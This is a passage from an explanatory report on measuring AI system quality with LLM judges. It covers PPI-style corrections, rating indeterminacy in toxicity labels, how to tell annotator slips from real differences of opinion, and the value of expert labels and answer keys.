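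This analysis covers fixed values for the two rates, but the method uses ranges calculated from the same labels as the final estimate, so the evidence for the ranges comes from experiments. On a collection of toxic comments and another of unsafe chatbot responses, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Collecting about 10% more labels would give a similar improvement. Estimating separate error rates for responses on which the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 23% on the first collection and by more than 30% on the second. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

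The experiments estimated the failure rate of one system at a time. In a ranking, bounds that fit one system's responses may not fit another's.

### When several ratings are defensible

All these methods move the judge's scores towards the human labels, so their results can only be as accurate as the labels. If voters reward attractive but wrong answers, PPI will reproduce that preference.

Labels can also mislead when an item has more than one reasonable rating. A comment may be toxic if the reader takes it literally and harmless if it is a joke between friends. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most labeling tasks force people to choose one answer, and two people who see the same two possibilities, or a person and an LLM judge, may choose differently.

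This can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose 100 comments include 50 that are clearly harmless, 20 that are clearly toxic and 30 that could be either. People label those 30 harmless when they have to choose. Judge 1 interprets every comment as people do, but labels the 30 toxic when it has to choose. Judge 2 treats the 30 as clearly harmless, and also misses half of the clearly toxic ones.

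| | 50 harmless comments | 30 that could be either | 20 toxic comments | Matches with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One answer allowed** | | | | |
| People | Harmless | Harmless | Toxic | |
| Judge 1 | Harmless | Toxic | Toxic | 70 |
| Judge 2 | Harmless | Harmless | 10 toxic, 10 harmless | 90 |
| **All reasonable answers allowed** | | | | |
| People | Harmless | Both | Toxic | |
| Judge 1 | Harmless | Both | Toxic | 100 |
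| Judge 2 | Harmless | Harmless | 10 toxic, 10 harmless | 60 |

A moderator who wants to remove every comment that could reasonably be toxic needs Judge 1, which finds all 50 of them, rather than Judge 2, which finds 10. But a check with forced answers would select Judge 2.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times when it had to pick one answer and ten times when it could pick all reasonable answers. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the single answers people were forced to pick, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers compared full sets of reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove matched people's decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small's did.

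The data sets in that comparison contained only forced answers from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose one rating would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on what they had measured for the judges. The reversal is therefore a plausible result, not a direct measurement of what people thought. It also did not occur on one of the language tasks, where both approaches selected the same judge.

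The evidence that judges treat such items differently is firmer, because it includes both kinds of answers from the judges. When a judge rated a summary as not fluent, it would also have accepted "fluent" as an answer 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

When people must choose a single answer, their labels don't contain enough information to work out afterwards which answers they considered reasonable. If 30% of people call a comment toxic, perhaps 30% are sure it is and 70% are sure it isn't, or perhaps everyone considers both answers reasonable and 30% happen to choose "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't distinguish such cases unless the task tells people what to do when several answers apply. The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe", with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

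Otherwise, evaluators can ask people to select every answer they consider reasonable, though this takes more effort. If a dataset already has forced answers, collecting both forced answers and full selections on a small subset may be enough. With 100 such items, the researchers selected judges almost as good as those they selected with complete information. But they had to generate the human answers for this test too, and their method assumes that people resolve ambiguous items fairly uniformly.

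### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Even when each person has one definite answer, two people may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Averaging removes random mistakes but only hides differences of opinion.

We can't separate the two with only one vote per item. Suppose A's responses win 80 of 100 votes against B's, with a different voter for each prompt. The table lists three possible explanations and what further votes would show.

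| Explanation | Two people agree on an item | One person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| A's response is better on 80 prompts and B's on 20, and everyone sees it | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone prefers A's response on every prompt, but one vote in five is a slip | 68% | 68% |
| On every prompt, four people in five prefer A's response | 68% | 100% |

A second voter on each item would confirm or rule out the first explanation. Distinguishing slips from opinions requires asking the same person again, preferably after enough time for them to forget their first answer. Han and Kim had only one vote per battle, so they could make neither comparison.

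Noisy votes also reduce the number of human votes a judge can save. Suppose each of the two responses is better half the time, the judge always picks the better one, and voters pick the worse one in 20% of cases. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes is then 0.6, so r² is 0.36, and each vote combined with the judge's verdicts gives as much information as at most 1.56 votes without them. A low r² may therefore come from noise in the votes, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

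### What each kind of label adds

Repeated labels show how much of the disagreement is error and how much is opinion. But as with judge scores, labeling more prompts is better for estimating a system's average score. An evaluator can therefore label each prompt once for the correction and repeat labels only on a subset.

Experts can recognize mistakes that ordinary voters miss, such as an attractive but invalid proof, but using experts doesn't remove differences of opinion. Expert labels are also expensive, so evaluators might use cheaper crowd workers as the judge in PPI and correct them with a few expert labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies here too, so if the crowd's majority vote is no more accurate than the system being evaluated, using it can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

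Checkable answers remove most of the uncertainty about the standard. They are also easier to reuse, because one answer key works for every system, whereas people have to label each new system's responses. If a program can compare the responses with the key, the evaluation needs no judge, so there are no judgments to correct. An answer key can still contain errors, and it covers only correctness, so it can't be used to decide which of two accurate explanations is clearer.

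A judge's error rates measured on checkable questions may not apply to open-ended ones, since those rates can change even between school subjects. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large's a − b for Gemma's answers was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology.
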